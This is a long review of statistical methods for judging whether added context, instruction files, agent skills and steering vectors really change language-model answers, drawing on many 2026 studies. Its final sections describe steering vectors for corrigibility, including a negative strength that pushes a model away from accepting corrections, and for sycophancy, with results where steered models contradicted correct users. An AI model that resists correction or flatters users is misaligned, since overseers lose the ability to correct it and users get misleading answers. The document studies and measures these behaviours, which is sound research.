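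To check against chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted. For Llama, 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 229 improvements, compared with 321 in the real data. For Qwen, the limit was 299 and the real count was 306, while its 254 reliably worsened questions did not exceed the shuffled count. But tossing a coin for the direction of each change, with 426 changes for Llama and 560 for Qwen, would give almost exactly the same 95% limits. The shuffle seems to have tested whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations, not whether the changes on single questions exceeded noise. If 426 is the right total for Llama, then 220 questions improved and 206 worsened, and neither number exceeds 229.

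Despite these objections, most of the largest changes must be real differences between the versions. The number of successful runs out of ten changed by at least four on about 300 questions for Llama, even using the lower count, and on about 470 for Qwen. If every question left in the analysis had an unchanged success rate of 50%, which is the noisiest case, chance would produce about 110 such changes for Llama and about 75 for Qwen.

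Cacioli also compared the index with single answers at temperature 0 for the Llama pair. Of the 329 questions whose single answer changed between right and wrong, the index classed 83 as not reliably changed. Of the 425 questions it classed as changed, 179 had single answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. The two methods therefore pick out quite different questions. The single answers weren't necessarily misleading in all those cases, because the index probably classed many unchanged questions as changed.

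#### Better error estimates

Giving each question its own standard error solves only part of the problem. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in none of ten baseline runs and in three of ten runs with context. The formula for ten runs gives an index of 2.07, which passes the threshold. But if three right answers were distributed at random among the 20 runs, all three would fall in the same condition 21% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that error estimates based on the normal curve usually understate the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and ten runs of one question are a much smaller sample. An exact calculation, like the one that gives 21%, avoids the approximation.

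Another approach is to estimate all the questions together, which can be done with HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In an analysis of agents on a set of practical tasks, a statistical model that allowed for extra variation in success rates fitted the data better than one that didn't. Chalmers and Campbell likewise use the change in the whole group to improve the estimate for each person, because someone in a group that is generally improving has probably improved too. In their simulations, this made real changes easier to detect but added a small bias for people who hadn't changed. With added context, the estimate for each question would depend partly on how much the context helped with other questions. The effect on other questions is sensible to use in a forecast, but it is weak evidence that the context improved a particular answer.

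### From model versions to added context

Cacioli's figures come from retrained models, so they don't measure how many answers a document or an instruction would improve. The method also works for added context if the runs are independent and the context is the only difference between the conditions. Interleaving the baseline and context runs, for example, helps keep a change on the server from affecting only one condition. The added text also needs to stay the same from run to run. If a search engine fetches different documents each time, the result measures the combined effect of the search engine and the documents.

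Even a real change in a model's answers to a question may have nothing to do with the added context's content. In *Effectiveness of a manual dexterity training program to improve executive functioning*, the reliable change index classed 11 of 20 trained preschool children as improved on one dexterity test. It also classed 5 of 25 untrained children as improved and none as worse. Measurement error alone should produce apparent improvements in about 2.5% of children, so the untrained children had probably become more skilful or got used to the test. For a model, a placebo context serves as the untrained group. To credit the content with a gain on one question, an experimenter also needs enough runs of that question with the placebo.

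### Does the gain come back?

A check by repetition avoids most of the trouble with standard errors. An experimenter splits the baseline runs at random into two halves, does the same with the context runs, and calculates every question's gain twice:

gain 1 = success in context half 1 − success in baseline half 1

gain 2 = success in context half 2 − success in baseline half 2

If the context affects some questions more than others, questions with large gains in the first calculation will tend to have large gains in the second. The correlation between the two sets of gains measures this consistency. The runs with context and the baseline runs both need to be split between the two calculations. If both calculations use all the baseline runs, a question that does badly at baseline by chance will show an inflated gain in both, and the correlation will be about 0.33 even if the context does nothing.

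Zhang and colleagues ran this check on the changes that gibberish caused, with 20 runs per condition and 200 random splits. The average correlation across eight models was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Individual results varied more widely. On GPQA, the correlation was 0.89 for Mistral Large 3 and 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b. Half the runs give noisier gains than all of them, so Zhang and colleagues adjust the correlation r upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula:

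reliability with all the runs = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

This raises 0.89 to 0.94 and 0.22 to 0.36. A list of the questions that gibberish affected most would be quite trustworthy for Mistral Large 3 but mostly noise for gpt-oss-120b.

A low correlation is possible even if the context helped, since an equal gain on every question would also give a correlation of about zero. In that case, there would be no point in looking for the answers that improved most.

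The experimenter can also use the halves to measure how much a selected group really gained, by choosing the questions with one half of the runs and measuring their gain with the other. In the example with 100 improved questions out of 1,000, the 32 or so flagged questions had all gained at least 50 points, but on fresh runs they would gain about 8 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much gibberish lowered GPT-5.5's success on the MMLU-Pro questions that gibberish harmed most, the worst tenth. The drop was 20.6 points when they used the same runs to choose the questions and measure the effect, and 12.0 points when they used separate runs. The second figure is a fair estimate of the average drop for the chosen questions, but some of them may not belong to the true worst tenth, and the average doesn't show which.

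Choosing questions by the model's baseline uncertainty doesn't solve this either, because Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty was related to the size of a change but not to its direction. To identify particular questions that the context improved, an experimenter has to run the most likely candidates more times, but can reduce the total by dropping the other questions after the first half of the runs.

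## When added text changes a model's work, how often are the results better?

An answer key shows whether an added text corrected more answers than it made wrong, even if nobody can say which particular answers the text improved. Yu and colleagues counted these changes for five kinds of insertion, from blank spaces to a stronger model's explanations. They used questions that come with a background passage, inserted the text after one sentence of the passage at a time, and averaged the results over all the positions.

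Blank spaces add no information, and a repeated or paraphrased sentence adds only emphasis. An explanation written by the tested model makes explicit information that the model already had. A "teacher" explanation, written by the larger GPT-5.4-Mini, can add knowledge that the tested model lacks. The explaining model was given the passage but not the question or the options, so it couldn't just state the answer.

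In one question, a motorcyclist hits a child and tells the mother that his insurance will pay the medical bills. The model has to decide whether his statement is admissible in court, and for what purpose. After the sentence where the mother takes the stand, the teacher added only that she would describe a conversation at the hospital. The self-written explanation was that her testimony was crucial for establishing his liability and possible negligence. That points towards a wrong option, since American courts don't accept insurance as proof of negligence.

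Seven open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered 6,249 questions from three sources: medical exams (MedQA), five history, law and medicine subjects from MMLU, and DRUID, a set of claims to check against evidence. The table shows the results for the medical questions as percentages. The last two columns show how often a teacher explanation turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

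| Model | Baseline | With blanks | With teacher explanations | Corrected | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1b | 21.2 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3b | 52.9 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-4b | 45.7 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| OLMo-7b | 40.6 | 40.8 | 47.6 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-8b | 53.6 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Gemma-27b | 67.0 | 67.7 | 73.9 | 9.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-72b | 73.4 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

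If every model counts equally, 60% of the answers that teacher explanations switched between right and wrong on this set went from wrong to right. The share was 53% on MMLU and 39% on DRUID. A DRUID claim has just two possible verdicts, and the models already had 71 to 90% of them right, so they had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. When the added text was only blank spaces, the share on the medical questions was 46%.

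The blanks also change the verdict on Llama-8b. Compared with its baseline, teacher explanations cost this model 1.4 points, which looks like harm. But blanks cost it 7.3 points, so what the explanations said seems to have been worth about 6 points, and the interruption cost slightly more than that. (The match is rough, because the blanks were as long as the original sentence and not as long as the explanation.)

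People usually add text at the end of the passage, just before the question. For most methods and models, that position worked about as well as any other. Yu and colleagues tried to predict the good positions from ten features of the neighbouring sentence, such as its length and its overlap with the question, but did no better than chance. So anyone who reports the best position probably chose it after seeing the results.

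### A test of direction

Yu and colleagues don't accept a rise in accuracy as proof that a text led a model towards the right answers, because text that changes answers without favouring correct ones can also raise accuracy. They take each answer directly from the model's probabilities, without random sampling, so such a gain would reappear on every rerun.

Their sign-randomisation test starts from the margin, which measures how close the model came to answering differently:

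margin = log p(right option) − log p(strongest wrong option)

The margin is positive when the model is right. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong option 50%. The margin is log(0.3 ÷ 0.5), or −0.51. If an explanation swaps the two probabilities, the margin becomes +0.51, a change of +1.02.

Yu and colleagues then randomly keep or reverse the change from each insertion, with equal probability. In this example, reversing it would lower the margin to −1.53 and leave the answer wrong. After doing this for every question and position, they count the corrected and broken answers again. A thousand such rounds show what to expect from changes of the same sizes in random directions. A text passes if its real share of corrected answers is above the middle 95% of the random rounds and its real share of broken answers is not.

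The average of the random rounds follows from simple algebra. A wrong answer can become right in them only if its margin changed by more than its distance from zero. It then becomes right half the time, whichever way it really moved. So

corrected in random rounds = ½ × (wrong answers that crossed zero + wrong answers that moved just as far the other way)

and the same holds for right answers that become wrong. Roughly speaking, a text passes if its large changes moved the wrong answers mostly up and didn't move the right answers mostly down.

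Teacher explanations passed the test in 8 of the 21 combinations of model and question set. Self-written explanations passed in 6, blanks and repeated sentences in 4 each, and paraphrases in 2. A text with no tendency to make results better or worse should pass about once in 40 tries.

#### A nine-point gain that fails

Teacher explanations raised Gemma-4b's accuracy on the medical questions from 45.7% to 55.0%, the largest gain of any combination, but this result failed the test. The explanations corrected 14.1% of the answers, far above the random range of 7.8 to 8.7%. However, they also changed 4.7% from right to wrong, above the random range's upper limit of 3.8%. Repeated sentences passed the test with OLMo-1b on DRUID, though they raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, correcting 2.5% of the answers and making 2.4% wrong.

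Anyone who wants right answers would prefer the result that failed the test. Gemma-4b's gain is more than seven times its standard error, which can't be much above 1.2 points with 1,270 questions. Blanks gave the same model only 0.9 points. The test measures whether a text moves answers in a consistent direction, but a text that moves them inconsistently can still be very useful.

Regression to the mean may explain some of the inconsistency. An answer that is barely right at baseline may be right only because of the passage's exact wording, which any insertion changes. Barely right answers then tend to get worse and barely wrong ones to improve, even if the added text also teaches the model a lot. By the formula above, Gemma-4b's explanations moved 4.7% of answers from right to wrong and about 2.3% equally far in the good direction.

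A large benefit also makes the test harder to pass. The random rounds keep the size of every change, so half of Gemma-4b's real corrections count as chance in them. On average, these rounds corrected 8.2% of the answers and broke 3.5%, a gain of 4.7 points, even though they are supposed to have no direction. That is five times the gain from blanks, so the random rounds are a poor estimate of what meaningless text would do.

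#### Seven coins for one passage

The medical passages had about seven sentences each. The test treats each position as a separate coin toss, which makes sense only if the seven changes are unrelated. But they come from one question and one model, and they often agree. When a text changed the verdict on a medical question at all, it did so at more than half of the positions on average. With OLMo-1b, blanks did so at 92% of positions.

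Tossing a separate coin for each position makes the random range too narrow, because the tosses within a passage partly cancel out. If all seven positions moved together, the correct range would be about 2.6 (√7) times as wide. Gemma-4b's explanations would still fail, since the range for breakages would end at about 4.3%, but OLMo-1b's repeated sentences would no longer pass. In this worst case, a text with no directional effect would also pass the published test in three or four of 21 combinations, and blanks passed in four. The positions probably move together less than this, so some of those four passes may reflect a real effect. Tossing one coin per passage would remove the doubt. Yu and colleagues do keep all positions of a passage together when they estimate uncertainty elsewhere in the paper.

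### A model that does worse than guessing

Random changes can raise accuracy if a model starts below the level of guessing. Suppose added text makes a model guess on a share q of the questions, regardless of whether its old answers were right. With k options per question,

change in accuracy = q × (1/k − old accuracy)

The commonly used version of MedQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and OLMo-1b started at 21.2%. If blanks made it guess afresh on 96% of the questions, it would lose three quarters of its right answers on those questions, or 15.3% of all questions. It would also correct a quarter of its wrong answers on them, or 18.9% of all questions. The actual figures were 15.3% broken and 18.8% corrected. The 96% was fitted only to the first figure, so the second could have differed from the prediction.

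All five kinds of insertion brought OLMo-1b to between 24.4% and 25.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The original prompts must have led the model to do slightly worse than chance, perhaps by making it choose one letter too often, and any insertion was enough to disrupt that effect. The gain is repeatable and may be statistically significant, but it has nothing to do with medicine. The same disruption lowers the score of a model that starts above 25%. A model that scores 53.6% would lose about 7 points if it guessed on a quarter of the questions.

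### Retrieved passages

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Whether this helps depends largely on whether the passages are sufficient context, meaning they contain enough information to answer the question. A passage can be relevant without being sufficient. If someone asks when a bridge opened, an article about its architect is relevant, but the only date in it may be the architect's year of birth. A model that would have given the right date without the article may now answer with the birth year.

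With s for the share of questions that get sufficient passages,

accuracy with retrieval = s × accuracy with sufficient passages + (1 − s) × accuracy with insufficient ones

Suppose a model scores 50% without documents, 85% with sufficient passages and 35% with insufficient ones. If retrieval finds sufficient passages for 60% of the questions, accuracy rises to 65%. At 30%, accuracy stays the same, and below that it falls. If a better model scores 70% without documents but the same as the first model with them, retrieval has to find sufficient passages for 70% of the questions to keep accuracy from falling.

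Two results from 2026 fit this pattern. Retrieval helped greatly in *CUE-R*, where the model got few questions right without it. With the medical assistant in Zanzibar, retrieval harmed the larger model more, as one would expect if that model got more questions right without it. A single average score isn't enough to confirm that explanation.

A passage that contains the right answer can also mislead a model, because the model still has to pick out the right sentence. In the test by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, the model switched to a wrong answer even though the passage about Henry VIII's wives contained the right one.

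Sorting questions by whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer them is a good way to find where a retrieval system fails. If a grader judges the passages without seeing the model's answers, the sorting doesn't cause regression to the mean. Insufficient passages on the same subject also make a close placebo for sufficient ones. Yu and colleagues removed the DRUID claims that lacked enough evidence, because a method could otherwise fail only because evidence was missing. Their figures therefore don't show how well the same insertions would work with a search engine that often returns the wrong passages.

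### Agents that follow their instructions

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Many software projects keep a file for such agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project, its tools and its conventions. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four agents 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added such a file. On both sets, each agent worked once without a file and once with one generated by a language model. On the second set, it also worked with the developers' own file.

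The files clearly changed how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests, searched and read more files, and produced more text while reasoning.

The agents didn't solve noticeably more tasks. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects (p = 0.87) and 2 points on the others (p = 0.37), while raising the cost by 20% and 23%. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points (p = 0.21) and the cost by about 19%. That gain and its p-value imply a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a gain of around 6 points. This rules out a large benefit, but developers' files may still help modestly.

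Files written by developers led to better results than generated ones, with a p-value of 0.038. Both kinds of file serve the same purpose in the same place, so the difference probably comes from their content. But this was one of four such tests, and a result this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 could be luck. Files generated by a stronger model were no better overall. Success rose by about 2% on the popular projects and fell by about 3% on the others.

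Gloaguen and colleagues also tested whether the files helped agents find the right place in the code sooner, as a project overview should. Most generated files, and 8 of the 12 from developers, included such an overview. The files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real solution had changed. One agent took longer because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although its prompt already contained the text.

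#### Two more tests of the same files

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions: no file, the whole file in every prompt, and a set of topic files that the agent could consult when it wanted. Anthropic's Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex 17, from three projects, with three runs per condition. The 288 runs with a valid result gave these pass rates:

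| Agent | No file | Whole file | Files to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These differences could all be due to chance, but with so few tasks the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 10 points. Khatri also read the near misses, in which the agent failed only a few of the hidden tests, and found mistakes of design and precision. In one, the agent wrote code that retried after a failure, when it should have renewed a login token before it expired. A guide to the project's conventions probably would not have prevented this mistake.

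Behaviour changed most on opshin, a compiler whose file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the file available to consult. The average attempt took 45 minutes without the file and 34 minutes with it. Khatri calls this pattern exploratory because it turned up after the main analysis and only three of the four tasks followed it. If it holds, the warning saved time but did not improve the code.

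Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied time and cost in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran Codex on 124 small changes to ten projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file. The file cut the median time from 99 to 70 seconds and the median amount of text the agent wrote by 17%. They left correctness to later work and only checked 50 tasks by hand to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. A shorter run could mean that the agent found the right code sooner or skipped a check that would have caught a mistake.

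Even the efficiency results differed across the three experiments. Codex's time and output hardly changed in Khatri's runs, while costs rose in those of Gloaguen and colleagues. The tasks, models and measures all differed, so each result may be correct for its own setting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide, treats an agent's reading and following a file as proof that the treatment was delivered, and uses task results and costs to judge whether it helped. Similarly, a blood test in a drug trial can show that patients took the drug, but not that it cured them.

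### Instructions that raise success

Some added instructions make agents succeed more often. A skill is a package of instructions for one type of job, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent can load when needed. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks from eight fields, each with automatic tests and a set of skills chosen by experts. The skills had to explain how to handle a class of problems and couldn't contain the solution to the task. Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, the pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, and all 18 improved.

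The gains were largest on tasks that depend on specialised procedures a model is unlikely to have learned in training. They reached 28.8 points in natural science, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. On one task, 1 of 54 runs succeeded without the skills and 51 of 54 with them. Results got worse on thirteen tasks, but the largest loss was 7.4 points, or 4 runs in 54, which could easily be due to chance.

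The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what skills do in ordinary use. When building the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference. That is reasonable for comparing skills, but it removes many of the cases in which skills do nothing. They also acknowledge that they had no control of matching length, so some of the gain could come from the longer prompt.

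Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points, so adding instructions isn't enough by itself to improve results. But this test isn't a clean placebo, because some agents never opened the skills they had written, and writing them used up effort that could have gone into the task. Extra length is also unlikely to explain a jump from 1 success to 51.

#### Ninety-eight skills for programmers

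Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public skills for software work in *SWE-Skills-Bench* and got a very different result. They wrote ten requirements for each skill, based on what it claims to teach, and ran four combinations of model and agent program on every requirement, once with the skill and once without. Over 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. In 69% of the pairs, both runs passed exactly the same checks. In another 6%, the share passed differed by at least 50 percentage points, and gains and losses were about equally common.

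Han and colleagues also used a test with random signs, but they first averaged each requirement's results over the four combinations and then gave each requirement one sign. This avoids assigning separate signs to related results. Ten requirements have only 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so all of them can be checked. Four skills came out as helpful and two as harmful. Among 98 useless skills, about five would cross the same threshold by chance, so finding six is weak evidence that any of them had a real effect.

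Two of the six are convincing for other reasons. A skill for Viper, a library that manages a program's settings, raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 points, and a skill for a Python feature called asyncio lowered it by 17.0. For each skill, the results moved in the same direction in all four combinations. The logs also show how the Viper skill worked. The model used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, but wrote its own, less reliable code in half of the runs without it.

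Agents can also fail because they follow a skill closely. One task asked for four files in a folder named ci. The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line placed the file in a different folder. The agent passed all 16 checks without the skill but two with it, because it copied the template's location. Han and colleagues found that in 39 of the 118 worst losses, the agent using the skill had put its work in the wrong place or left it out. In a log, copying a folder name from a template and adopting the Viper library both look like successful use of a skill.

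#### Skills against a placebo

Other researchers have added the control that *SkillsBench* lacked. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, gave four models skills that matched their web development projects, and in a further condition gave them an irrelevant skill of nearly equal length. The difference between the irrelevant skill and no skill is the effect of length. The difference between the matching and the irrelevant skill is the effect of content. These are the changes in the share of tasks that each model solved within two attempts:

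| Model | Matching skill against none | Effect of length | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 points | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 points | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 points | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 points | −0.2 | −1.1 |

All four models did worse with the matching skill, but apparently for different reasons. Length accounts for most of Sonnet's loss and more than all of Qwen's, so a shorter version of the same skill might help them. Length did little harm to the other two models, which seem to have been misled by the content. The content effects are small, and Sonnet's could be due to chance, so the evidence for these explanations is stronger for Sonnet and Qwen than for the other two.

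The losses were clearest on easy tasks, where they ranged from 4 to 11 points. Yang and Fan suspect that the skills made the agents too rigid. An agent that fails its first attempt at an easy task can usually recover by trying a different layout or name, but it has less freedom to do so when a skill prescribes one. A model that already knows how to do a job also gains little from instructions.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports almost the same pass rate with data science skills written by a model as with a placebo, which was equally long guidance on office supplies. The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the data science skills, and 66.9% with the placebo. The difference between the skills and the placebo was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +3.4.

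Content matters in some experiments that keep the form of the added text the same. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same intended use, one helpful and one harmful. On 30 tasks in a simulated set of phone apps, another model succeeded 23% of the time with no skill, 40% with the helpful skills and 20% with the harmful ones. With only 30 tasks, chance could have affected these rates considerably, but length and format are unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between the two kinds of skill. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) reports that renaming or paraphrasing a skill largely preserved its effect on reasoning problems, while putting different instructions under the old name removed the largest gains.

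#### The right skill for the wrong agent

As with retrieved passages, a skill can be relevant and still lack what the task needs. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection for alternative skills for 23 *SkillsBench* tasks. The most relevant skill for a task was often not the most useful. When they ranked the candidates by how many of the task's required operations each supported, the top-ranked skill's pass rate rose by 4 to 6 percentage points. On 23 tasks, that is about one extra success, so the idea needs a larger test.

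Cheng and colleagues also ran all 87 tasks with nine combinations of model and agent program. On 37% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance would produce some of this, since a skill with no effect will seem to help some combinations and hurt others. But Yang and Fan found almost no correlation between a skill's effects on different models, and Han and colleagues found little correlation between their four combinations. A good result with one agent is therefore weak evidence that a skill will help another.

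In the experiment by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini gained the most from a skill for the testing tool Vitest, 41 points over ten requirements, because the skill led it to install missing software that the tests needed to run. The model installed that software for only four of the ten requirements without the skill and for all ten with it. The other three combinations already installed it for nine or ten of the requirements, and the skill brought them no consistent benefit.

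## What does changed behaviour prove about a steered model?

A steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so people can't read it to see what it is about, as they can with a skill or a retrieved passage. Its makers name it after the effect they want, such as "honesty" or "refusal". If the model behaves differently when they add the vector, the name may be right, or the vector may have disturbed the model in some other way that changes the same score. To find out which, an experimenter has to compare the vector with other vectors.

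### Building a vector from pairs of answers

The best-known method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. One of the behaviours they targeted was corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes and corrections. A typical question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. The method has five steps:

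1. Write out the question twice, once followed by the answer A and once by the answer B.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the answer letter, at one chosen layer (one of the stages of calculation between input and output).
3. Subtract the activations for the unwanted answer from those for the wanted one.
4. Repeat this for hundreds of questions and average the differences.
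5. When the model answers a new prompt, multiply the average by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer, for every token after the prompt. A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

If activations consisted of only two numbers, three questions might give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) between the yes and no activations. Their average is (2, 0). The first number remains because it differs consistently between yes and no, while the second cancels because it depends on the particular question. The difference between the letters A and B also cancels if each is the wanted answer equally often. Adding the average at a strength of 1.5 changes an activation of (5, 4) to (8, 4).

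On 50 new questions, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 57% without steering, 83% with the vector added and 45% with it subtracted. When the model also had a written instruction to be corrigible, adding the vector raised the figure from 79% to 93%. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers on these same questions, which can exaggerate the effect at the best-scoring layer (the winner's curse), but the best layers were similar for all the behaviours they tested.

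### Any strong push changes the output

A model's later layers calculate the output from the activations that reach them. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction makes those activations unusual, so the text changes and, as the vector grows, eventually becomes garbled. A changed output therefore shows that the vector was large enough to have an effect, whatever it represents. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, which serves the same purpose as a placebo context in a test of added text.

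Many vectors easily beat this control. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for using analogies raised a model's score from about 3.2 to 3.9, while random vectors of equal length left it where it was. But a random direction isn't always neutral. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at high strength. Compared with no steering, the real vector raised the behaviour by about 17 points in one direction and lowered it by 24 in the other, so it looked better at suppressing the behaviour than at promoting it. Compared with the random direction, it raised the behaviour by 24 points and lowered it by 18. (Another random direction might have given a different baseline again.)

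Comparing a steering vector only with a random direction can also be too weak a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three other structured vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so the effect wasn't specific to the intended task.

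Some of the change in a steered model's behaviour may come from the strength setting rather than the direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely steer a model successfully at a fixed strength, but can when the strength adapts to the context. A control for an adaptive method therefore needs the same adaptive strength.

### Controls of equal dose

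Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that comparing steering vectors of equal length isn't fair. A model is much more sensitive in some directions than in others, so one of two equally long vectors may barely affect it while the other disrupts everything it writes. They instead match vectors by their effect on unrelated text, adjusting each vector's strength until the KL divergence between the model's steered and unsteered predictions on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a vector that causes a divergence of 0.025 at strength 1 needs a strength of about 2. They set the strength without looking at the target behaviour, so they couldn't tune it to favour the real vector.

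Their main test used a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. On 128 questions, the vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 on a logarithmic scale. They compared this with 320 control vectors from each of three families. Isotropic vectors point in completely random directions. PCA vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most. Sign-randomized vectors come from the same pairs of answers as the sycophancy vector, but a coin toss decides which answer in each pair to subtract from the other.

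| Control vectors | 95% had an effect below | Exceeded the real effect | Cosine with the real vector of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The vector clearly beat the first two families. For the third, the p-value was (4 + 1) ÷ (320 + 1), or 1.6%. This was above the 1% threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, but below the more common threshold of 5%.

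#### A placebo with some of the drug in it

The sign-randomized vectors did so well because some of them pointed in a similar direction to the real vector, as the last column of the table shows. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. A quarter of the sign-randomized vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that had a larger effect than it did had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

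Tossing coins can't completely remove the link with sycophancy, though that was its purpose. If all the pairs gave exactly the same difference, their average after the tosses would be a shorter copy of the real vector, pointing forwards or backwards, unless the tosses split evenly. Matching the dose would then restore the copy's strength. Real pairs agree only in part, so the copies are imperfect. Using more pairs doesn't help much, because the shared and unshared parts of their differences shrink at about the same rate in the average.

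Losing to four near-copies is weak evidence against a vector. Luo and colleagues still report the result as a failure because they had fixed the rule beforehand, but they say only that they failed to establish a specific effect, not that there is none. Their full test also required the vector to beat the controls on the questions where it worked worst. The vector failed this requirement against all three families, with the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects at −1.5. They don't know how often this part of the test would detect a real benefit, so this failure is also inconclusive.

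#### What 960 control vectors show

The control vectors also show that a vector can point in quite a different direction from the real one and still have most of its effect. Those at nearly right angles to the real vector had an average effect of about 1.2, or 29% of the real vector's effect. The average effect was 3.1 (73%) at a cosine of about 0.3, and 4.1 (97%) at about 0.9. A strong result therefore doesn't show that somebody has found the model's single direction for sycophancy. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

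The isotropic random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average. This is odd, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so any effect that reverses with the direction should average out to zero. The result suggests that disturbing this model in almost any way makes it look less sycophantic. Perhaps the model initially gave the sycophantic answers much higher probability, and the disturbance narrowed the gap. Whatever the reason, a random vector at the same dose would achieve about a quarter of the 4.23.

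But most of the effect depends on the direction. When Luo and colleagues reversed the real vector, the score fell by 3.90. If the vector had merely disturbed the model, reversing it should still have raised the score.

#### Vectors that pass

To check that a vector could pass their test, Luo and colleagues also tried one that makes a model continue an English text in French. It passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, beating all three families on the average question and on the worst ones. For this experiment they balanced the coin tosses, with eight in each direction in every block of 16 pairs, so anything common to all the pairs cancelled exactly. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

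This is good evidence that some steering vectors have the effects they are named for. It depends on the assumption that, without a real effect, each pair would be equally likely to point either way. Luo and colleagues calculate that a small departure from this assumption could undo all three passes.

### Correcting users or contradicting them

Shifting a model away from sycophancy with a vector doesn't prove that its answers improved. Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,024 new factual claims and three models. Qwen's preference moved in the intended direction by 0.37, and Gemma's moved the wrong way by 0.13. Accuracy didn't reliably rise in any of the three. A preference can grow without changing the model's answer.

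Luo and colleagues also wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user states the right one. A model that has become better at correcting mistakes should improve on the first kind and do no worse on the second. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, which is the result that someone testing a vector against sycophancy would naturally report. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the models seem to have become more inclined to disagree with the user whether or not the user was right. In the fourth, accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, so the higher score didn't come with more right answers.

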